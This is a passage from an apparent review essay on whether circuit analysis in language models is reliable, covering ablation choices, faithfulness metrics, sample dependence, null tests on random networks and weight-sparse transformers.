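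Much of the first team's evidence is consistent with both interpretations. Any quantity that depends only on which object lands in a given place can also be written in terms of one of the two representations they found, plus a constant. Testing whether the weights use that representation therefore can't distinguish matrix multiplication from a check on positions. Stander and colleagues wrote that understanding why the two interpretations diverged took extensive effort, and that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in one's conclusions even in such a simple setting.

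*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts left much of the networks' structure unexplained. It offers a combined explanation and tests whether that explanation can be used to prove guarantees about each network's performance. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed did not fit the new explanation.

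Each revision produced a clearer account than the last, so the revisions don't show that the networks are beyond understanding. But they do suggest caution about circuits in language models. An S5 network has only 14,400 possible inputs, and several teams have examined such networks closely. Hardly any language-model circuits have had that much scrutiny, and nobody can check a language model on every possible input.

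### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) made the first serious attempt to find out whether circuit analysis works on much larger models. They studied the company's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which is over 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They looked only at how Chinchilla gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter (A, B, C or D), not at how it determines which answer is correct.

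A small model would not have worked for this study. On a version of the test with worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as chance, while the large one did so 68% of the time. Lieberum and colleagues still made the problem easier in familiar ways, by picking an algorithmic task and using six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well.

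The researchers successfully identified 45 heads and MLP layers, out of 5,200, that accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. When they replaced the activity of all 45 at once with activity from a prompt with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. These components were only the last steps of the circuit, but the researchers also found some earlier ones. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attended to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output.

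Explaining what these heads respond to was harder. The team guessed that the heads track position in a list, such as "the second option". They compressed the part of each head that determines where it attends down to three dimensions, with no loss of performance on ordinary questions, and then changed the prompts. Changing the punctuation made little difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

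The search methods worked on a model about 500 times larger, but the explanation held only in part. The model's size may not be the reason, because few people had tested the heads of small models on such varied prompts. Lieberum and colleagues present their semantic tests as an answer to a weakness in earlier work. The explanations for small models might also have held only in part under the same tests.

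### The same tasks across sizes

Tigges and colleagues studied the same four tasks in Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, following each model through training. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement. For each training checkpoint they examined, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

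The results suggest that some findings carry over to larger models. Name mover heads appeared in models of different sizes after similar amounts of training, between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Researchers also worked out the algorithm for identifying indirect objects in the 160-million-parameter model, then measured how much of the effect at each step passed through the expected heads in models up to 17 times larger. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer.

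The individual parts were less stable than the algorithm. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover early in training but later stopped, and other heads took over. That model's circuit also lacked the duplicate token heads found in the larger models. A claim about head 4.6 therefore may not hold after further training of the same model, let alone in a different one. Even retraining from scratch can change how many heads are needed. By the measure in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the smallest adequate set had four heads in GPT-2 small, at the stricter of two thresholds, and only two or three in the retrained models.

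The Pythia result may not carry over to other models or tasks. Tigges and colleagues point out that they studied one family of models, all trained on the same data, and only tasks that small models can do. People want large models for harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, and the researchers think it very possible that such tasks would show different trends.

### Reuse across tasks

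A circuit might also carry over to another task in the same model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* because, if every behaviour had its own separate circuit, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, because the small model was poor at their second task. They first found the indirect-object circuit again in the larger model, with minor differences. In the second task, Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads, the two circuits shared 25, or 78%. That figure depends on a cutoff at the top 2% of heads, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact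 way to measure overlap.

Their next experiment, which used an explanation of one task to improve performance on another, is more persuasive. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task, were active but spread their signal over all the colours. The researchers adjusted four heads so that the circuit behaved as it does with names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%.

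However, they had picked Colored Objects because they expected it to need a similar process, so 78% is not an estimate of the overlap between two arbitrary tasks. They mention that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially nothing with the indirect-object circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reasonably concludes that researchers should not assume either that components will be reused in a new setting or that they won't. In its tests, reuse was partial when heads chosen on symbolic prompts were tested on the same kind of problem in ordinary language.

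### Whether larger models could be easier

Larger models might be easier to explain in some respects. A small model with limited capacity may handle the same idea separately in English, French and Chinese, while a larger one can use a single general mechanism. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher share of features that respond to a concept regardless of language than a smaller model did. A researcher can then explain one shared feature instead of a separate one for each language.

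In the Pythia study, the circuits of larger models tended to change less during training. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are hard to explain because they also work against the correct name. Merullo and colleagues found that the corresponding head in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model choose the correct one.

But Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models had larger circuits on all four tasks. The correlation between model size and the number of components ranged from 0.6 on the pronoun task to 0.9 on the greater-than task. A larger model may therefore have clearer parts but also more of them, which matters a great deal when a person has to explain each one.

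## How prompts, ablations and averages can make a circuit look clean

After choosing a behaviour and a model, a researcher still has to choose prompts, a replacement value for ablations, a measure of success, a pruning threshold and a way to combine results across prompts. Each choice can change how clean the circuit looks.

### What each choice can hide

Templates make prompts comparable, but they leave out variety that might activate other mechanisms. If a model identifies indirect objects in three ways and the templates trigger only one, the analysis will find one clean circuit. Small details of the templates can also affect a circuit's score. The indirect-object templates introduce the names in two orders, "John and Mary … John" and "Mary and John … John". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the published circuit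 scored consistently higher on the first order. A team that used only that order would have reported a higher score.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, which removes everything the component contributes. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over similar prompts, which removes only what varies between them. If every prompt calls for a name next, a component that signals this could look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. Leaving it out makes the circuit smaller.

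The logit difference compares only two tokens. With everything outside the circuit ablated, a model might rank "the" above any name, but the circuit would still get a perfect score if "Mary" stayed ahead of "John" by the usual margin. KL divergence, a common alternative, would detect the change because it measures how far apart two whole probability distributions are.

A high pruning threshold gives a small, easily explained diagram, but the discarded connections may matter a lot together even if each matters little alone. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, raising or lowering ACDC's threshold by a factor of about 2.5 changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

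Averages can hide errors that cancel out. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit alone has 8 on one and 0 on the other, both average 4. The gap between the averages is zero, although the circuit is off by 4 on each prompt. The faithfulness measure for the indirect-object circuit has this weakness, as one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out.

Trying several options and reporting one is a form of selection, even if nobody intends it. Suppose five defensible versions of an analysis give independent, normally distributed faithfulness scores with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the five will average about 72%, so a team that reports only that version gains about 12 points on average without finding a better circuit.

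Probably few researchers pick the highest score so directly. More often, a researcher gets a strange result, looks for a mistake in the method, finds something questionable and changes it. Each change may be a real improvement, but researchers have less reason to look for mistakes when a result is sensible, so they tend to stop checking once the circuit makes sense.

### The indirect-object circuit under other tests

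Wang and colleagues report that they initially ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template. That average still contained the information that some name occurred twice, so ablating the duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect the repetition, had little effect.

On that evidence, a team could have dropped seven heads and published a smaller circuit with a good score. Wang and colleagues instead switched to sentences with three different names, which removed the leak. They were right to, but they had a good idea of what those heads should be doing, and the same mistake would be much harder to notice in a circuit that nobody understands yet.

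The logit difference also varied widely between prompts, which the average alone doesn't show. Its mean was 3.56 and its standard deviation was about 40% of that, and Wang and colleagues had no good hypothesis for why. One standard deviation either side of the mean gives a range from about 2.1 to 5.0. The model gives the right name about 8 times the probability of the wrong one at the bottom of that range, and nearly 150 times at the top.

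Some of this variation may come from the meaning of the sentence. "Elizabeth decided to give a bone to" could continue with "a dog", whereas a kiss is more likely to go to a person. Wang and colleagues thought that each template probably used a slightly different circuit, and that they had found the one most active across the whole set. They always averaged over all the prompts, so they did not investigate differences between individual examples.

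One of the authors later re-tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method from Redwood Research. Ordinary ablation tests whether a model can do without the parts outside a circuit, while causal scrubbing can also test the explanation of the parts inside it. The researcher states what each component responds to, then replaces its activity on one input with its activity on another that should be equivalent under the explanation. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, its activity for 18 should work as well as its activity for 4. If performance drops, the component was carrying other information that mattered.

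Causal scrubbing also treats every path from input to output separately, so a head can receive the original information along one path and replaced information along another. This makes the test precise, but it takes a lot of compute because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The author tested two versions of the published circuit diagram as an explanation. The first version left only the circuit's attention heads intact, at the positions shown in the diagram, but let information pass through any MLP layer on the way. The model kept 50% of its original logit difference on average, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. The second version preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, and the average fell to 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

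These standard deviations measure the spread of individual results, not the uncertainty in the averages. Because they are larger than the averages, the scrubbed model must often have preferred the wrong name. If the results follow a bell curve, it preferred the wrong name in about 19% of cases in the first version and 37% in the second. The same calculation for the intact model, using its 40% spread, gives 0.6%, close to the 0.7% that Wang and colleagues measured. Some of the extra variation may come from the random choice of replacement inputs rather than differences between the prompts.

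The lower scores come from a different test than the original 87%, so they do not simply correct it. The 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages while leaving every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those through MLP layers. It is good evidence that the remaining heads account for most of the model's performance on the task. The scrubbing results suggest that the particular connections in the diagram account for much less of it. Those results were reported informally and come from a simple version of the test, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the drop.

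### How the ablation changes the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders made the most systematic study of these choices. They identified six decisions that define an ablation:

1. The units of the circuit, such as heads, neurons or features.
2. Whether to replace a component's whole output, its signal along one connection, or its signal along a complete path.
3. The replacement value.
4. Whether to intervene at every token position or only at some.
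5. Whether to remove information from an original prompt or restore it to an altered one.
6. Whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

The options that Miller and colleagues list as examples give 384 combinations, though some make little sense. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same combination.

Miller and colleagues then re-tested the indirect-object circuit. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised its score substantially. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Using activity from single prompts instead of averages also lowered it, but this difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven prompts per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more.

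The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did. Such a score shows that the explanation omits something outside the circuit that normally reduces this advantage, so it is no better than a score of 100%.

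The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score. The second method is not obviously better, because a prompt on which the full model scores 0.01 and the circuit scores 1 counts as 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, but even without them, the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

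They found similar sensitivity in a circuit for completing Python docstrings and in one for recalling which sport an athlete plays. The sports task shows how the choice of ablation alone can change the score. There are three possible sports, so a model with every component replaced by an average still gets about a third of the answers right by chance. If the replacement activity instead comes from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it favors a wrong answer, and the score falls to zero. The sports circuit itself also scored zero under that test. This does not refute the original claim, which was only about where the model recalls the fact.

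Some of these disagreements may have no right answer. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers that a compiler had built from a known program, so the true circuit was known. One transformer calculated the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not when its activity is replaced with activity from another input, which leaves the information intact.

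Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods against the zero-ablation version of the circuit, and none recovered it fully. But the methods used a different kind of ablation, or an approximation of it. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They argue that defining a circuit requires specifying the ablation and the measure as well as the set of prompts.

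Researchers whose results disagree have a good defence, since they may be answering different questions. But if several ablations are legitimate, selection also becomes easier, because a researcher can choose the question after seeing which one has a clean answer.

A high score may not even identify the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made many circuits of equal size by swapping some parts of known circuits for others. They checked whether the faithfulness score favoured the circuit that did better on new prompts. On most tasks, doing better meant giving the full model's answer more often, but on the greater-than task it meant picking a later year more often. On that task, the score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activity came from other prompts. When the replacement was zeros, it favoured the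 worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, slightly more often than chance. In those pairs, the favoured circuit picked a later year an average of 25.5 percentage points less often than the other circuit.

Miller and colleagues' argument explains part of this result. Geng and colleagues always judged which circuit was better using activity from other prompts, so the zero-ablation scores measured something different. But even when both tests used the same kind of ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by four automated methods. The score here was KL divergence, which depends on all the probabilities, whereas the quality test used only the chosen answer. The two can reasonably give different rankings, but a researcher who publishes the highest-scoring circuit would still sometimes publish the one that does worse on new prompts.

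### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Even with every setting fixed, the result depends on which prompts are in the dataset. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, so a connection's importance depends on the prompt as well as the network. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

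They then studied complete circuits for the tasks of indirect objects, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They searched with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages its estimates over several steps between the original prompt and the altered one. They repeated the search on 100 datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. This method, called bootstrapping, estimates how much a result would change with a different sample.

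Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. The overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. It averaged 0.56 across the bootstrapped datasets, which is the overlap between two circuits of 100 connections each that share about 72. Circuits were more stable when the datasets were newly generated or the prompts were paraphrased, with overlaps of about 0.8.

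Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven combinations of settings gave circuits of between 3 and 12 connections. One circuit of nine connections shared only one with the group's median circuit, which had six, for an overlap of 0.071. Two other combinations gave the same six connections, but the circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts under one and 82% under the other.

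Méloux and colleagues measured this instability but did not claim to have settled its cause. Some of it may come from small samples and rough approximations, which better methods could reduce. It could also mean that several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, so no amount of data would single one out. Their work on complete circuits covers only one family of search methods.

### Whether different circuits can describe one mechanism

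A more charitable explanation is that a network often has several routes for the same information, as with the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. If either of two routes is enough, ACDC can delete the first one it tests, but then it has to keep the second. Small differences between prompts can decide which route survives. Two searches would then return different subgraphs that both correctly describe the same mechanism.

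*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the best evidence for this view. In its main task, a model sees a repeated sequence of random words, such as "A B C D … A B C", and should predict D. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and got 75 circuits.

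Most of the apparent difference between the circuits for common and rare words also appeared when the researchers repeated the search with the same kind of words. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.39, only slightly higher than the 0.37 for circuits from different bands.

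The circuits nevertheless did much the same thing. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added those found for only one condition. The added connections helped on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In every model but the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. The researchers then swapped the model's internal state between prompts with common words and prompts with rare ones. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time.

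Tests like these could miss a real difference between mechanisms, so the researchers checked them on ten small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used separate groups of components for the two rules. In those six, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms from two descriptions of the same mechanism, at least in small models.

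A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, so the charitable explanation has good support on two tasks. In the largest model, however, circuits found on rarer words got 92% of prompts with more common words right, while circuits found on more common words got only 72% of prompts with rarer words right. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. They also chose the copying task because it involves only one mechanism, so success on it can't show that a messier behaviour also has a single mechanism behind its many circuits.

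The results from Méloux and colleagues fit this explanation only in part. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of the seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, although their overlap with the median circuit was sometimes as low as 0.09. These circuits could be alternative descriptions of one mechanism. The indirect-object circuits in the same model can't be good descriptions of the model, because they gave a different answer from it on most prompts. The search method may be the cause. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG circuits for models above 160 million parameters kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%.

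Other evidence suggests that the mechanism itself can vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced indirect-object circuits one prompt at a time and found systematically different circuits for different templates. A name mover head could keep its general role while carrying entirely different internal signals. This fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that each template had its own version of the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through different internal computations.

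The way researchers score a circuit can hide how much is missing from it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search did not select. In the largest Pythia model, doing this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. But keeping fewer connections can also raise the score, as Miller and colleagues found for the indirect-object circuit, so readers can't apply a standard correction to published figures.

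A published diagram supports a narrower claim than it seems to, even if many circuits describe one mechanism. Researchers may be right that a model copies the token that followed an earlier match, but the connections they drew may be only one of many sets that would have passed the same tests. Researchers who find several such sets can publish the easiest one to explain.

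## Whether the same methods find circuits where none exist

If many different sets of connections can pass the same tests, a set might also pass in a network that has no mechanism for the behaviour. A null test can check for this by repeating the analysis where there should be nothing to find.

The more often a search finds convincing circuits where no mechanism exists, the less a published circuit should persuade us. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a network has a certain mechanism, and that a search returns a convincing circuit 90% of the time when the mechanism is present. If the search also returns one 5% of the time when the mechanism is absent, finding a circuit raises the probability of the mechanism to about 95%. If it returns one 80% of the time when the mechanism is absent, the probability rises only to 53%, even though the circuit could look equally tidy.

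A circuit search has so many candidates that it could succeed by chance. There are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and about 10^210 ways to choose 68 of its 32,000 connections. Most of these subsets would be useless, but a good search doesn't choose among them at random.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan and colleagues showed that choosing which connections to keep can take the place of training the weights. They gave an image classifier random weights and never trained them. Instead, they trained a score for each connection and deleted the connections with the lowest scores. The remaining network classified photographs about as accurately as a smaller standard network does after normal training. The full random network was no more accurate than chance, so the search hadn't uncovered something the network was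 already doing.

Some circuit searches are more likely than others to find circuits where none exist. ACDC deletes a connection only if doing so barely changes the model's output, which limits how far the circuit's behavior can move from the original model's. A search that rewards good task performance has no such limit, so it could assemble a circuit that the model never uses.

### The dead salmon and the random BERT

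In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had not corrected for the number of places it tested. Casper raised the same problem of multiple hypotheses in interpretability research.

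Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, got a similar result from BERT, an older language model from Google. They set all its weights to random values, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its internal activity over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which this activity varied were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's internal activity, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not seen more accurately than chance.

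Some of the correlations may be due to chance, since the analysis tested many directions. The probe probably succeeded because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. "Wonderful" and "awful" therefore still produce different activity, and a probe can learn the difference. Its success doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

Neither experiment involved a circuit. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues rely on two earlier results. An exhaustive study of toy networks, also led by Méloux, found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods for matching a network to a high-level algorithm can produce explanations for random networks. Neither result comes from the kind of search that produced the well-known language-model circuits. Méloux and colleagues also cite work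 that found similar problems with sparse autoencoders and with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on several copies with random weights. If there are B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A low p-value means the trained network would be unusual in the random group. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a finding passes the usual 5% threshold only if the trained network beats all 20.

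Méloux and colleagues compared three probes on trained models with probes on 20 random copies of each model. Probes for sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for the latitude and longitude of places passed by the final layers. Méloux and colleagues still call the test "a very low bar", because a method can pass it and have other serious problems.

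They suggest using it on circuits too, with the circuit's fidelity to the network's behaviour as the score, but they did not try it. This would take some care, because a random GPT-2 has no real preference for "Mary" over "John". A researcher who calculated what percentage of the logit difference a circuit keeps would be dividing by a number close to zero. It would make more sense to measure how well the best subgraph of a random network can do the task, as Ramanujan and colleagues did for images.

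Some recent methods find little in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in individual dimensions of a model's internal activity, and repeats the search on random versions of three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. None of the 175 candidate features reached the threshold for discovery in two of them, and 11 did in the third. A search without labels produced one "feature" in 600 attempts, which responded to unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". This is good evidence that the features come from training, though again it concerns features, not circuits.

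### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They pointed out that the indirect-object paper gave a faithfulness score but no reference point, so readers can't tell how remarkable the score is. They proposed three properties of an ideal circuit, similar to Wang and colleagues' criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and developed a statistical test for each.

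The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model one prompt at a time. The null hypothesis is that each outscores the other about equally often, which the researchers defined as the circuit scoring higher on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of the differences, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in an average.

For the independence test, the researchers knock out the circuit and run the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score, as it should be if the circuit contains everything relevant.

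The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and measure how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the task, to estimate how much an irrelevant connection typically matters. The null hypothesis is that a real connection in the circuit matters more than most of these random ones. Because they test many connections, they require stronger evidence for each one, a correction the salmon analysis lacked.

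In all three tests, the null hypothesis describes the ideal circuit, and a circuit passes if the data don't contradict that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues tested two synthetic circuits, in compiled transformers like those Miller and colleagues used, and four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
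| Two synthetic circuits | Compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Toy model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Toy model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The passes deserve some caution, because a defective circuit will also pass if the test lacks the data to detect the defect. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens with the equivalence and independence tests.

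A circuit can fall short of these demanding standards and still be a real discovery, so Shi and colleagues added two easier tests, which compare the circuit with random subgraphs of the same trained model. They built each subgraph by adding random paths from the input to the output until it reached a chosen size. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random subgraph less than 90% of the time. They drew 100 random subgraphs, so by the usual calculation a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass.

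All four discovered circuits beat random subgraphs of the model. The subgraphs contained 90% of the model's connections for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, and 30% for the other two. The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of those subgraphs were missing something important. If a subgraph keeps each connection with a probability of 90%, the chance that it keeps all of some particular 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

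The other test checks whether knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random subgraph of equal size. All four circuits passed when the random subgraphs came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. Oddly, for the two circuits in GPT-2 small, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone, at least when the replacement activity came from altered prompts. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

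They summarise the discovered circuits as "far from being random subnetworks", which seems fair. But a published circuit has been selected by a search, so comparing it with 100 random subgraphs is a fairly weak test. It would be more informative to compare it with the best circuit the same search can find in a network without the mechanism.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The hardest case for null tests is a model designed to be understood, because its circuits are so easy to read that they seem to need no further check.

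In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

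Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, and for each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The search learns an on-off switch for every node, such as a neuron or a single channel of an attention head. It penalises errors on the task and every node it leaves on. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training data. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. For each model and task, they ran 256 pruning jobs to find good settings for the search.

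The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary dense model with a similar loss on its training data. One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it sets the closing mark.

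Gao and colleagues had stronger evidence for their circuits than readability. Ablating the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task. One circuit tracks the depth of nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. Because the prediction was surprising and proved correct in the unpruned model, it is strong evidence that this circuit describes something real. However, Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they chose "for their apparent simplicity".

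The search also rewards small circuits that do the task well, whether or not they work the way the model does, so it is open to the problem Ramanujan and colleagues demonstrated. Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, investigated this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable.

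Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went to the store," and should continue with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" for female names and "is" for male names, a pattern no sensible model of English follows. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of over 95%. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar score, but a 30-node circuit is still small.

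Some of that circuit may be real. The model needs to detect the gender of a name, and the search could have connected this signal to the wrong words. But a researcher who saw only the circuit and its score would have credited the model with a behaviour it doesn't have.

Circuits for real tasks had problems too. In one pruned pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the whole text, while in the original model it attended strongly to the name. The pruned model didn't need this because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names. Other nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One detected questions in the pruned model, but in the original its activity at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

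The clearest failure was on a simplified indirect-object task, with prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On such prompts, a circuit can match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender, and then only the first is right. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On same-gender prompts, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the resulting circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they were using a different rule from the model.

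Part of the explanation may be a normalisation step, in which the model rescales its vector to a standard size before computing the logits. Pruning removes most of the vector's contents, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, and a few nodes that contribute weakly in the full model can then determine the answer. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the original model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the rescaling does not fully solve the problem.

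Drori's results do not transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. He used different models and tasks, and he mostly replaced deleted nodes with zeros instead of averages because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought averages might have been more faithful, although a circuit for matching pronouns would then have needed about 100 nodes. He also says his evidence counts against the pruning method, not against training sparse models.

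It is unclear whether the OpenAI team has replied to Drori directly, but they had already conceded part of his point in their paper. Gao and colleagues write that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that some variant of that test is necessary for full confidence. They also argue that replacing nodes with averages is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, since unnatural activity should usually hurt performance. But a search over many combinations of deletions can find the unusual ones that help. One researcher who responded to Drori reported seeing similar effects in other work and suggested testing a circuit against random or deliberately hostile choices of what to delete.

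Later work gives some evidence that the sparse models themselves are interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in an OpenAI model and in Drori's models, with the dense Pythia-70M as a control. It finds explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the dense model. This difference makes it harder to argue that the method would produce such explanations for any model.

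### What a pass rules out, and how many circuits have one

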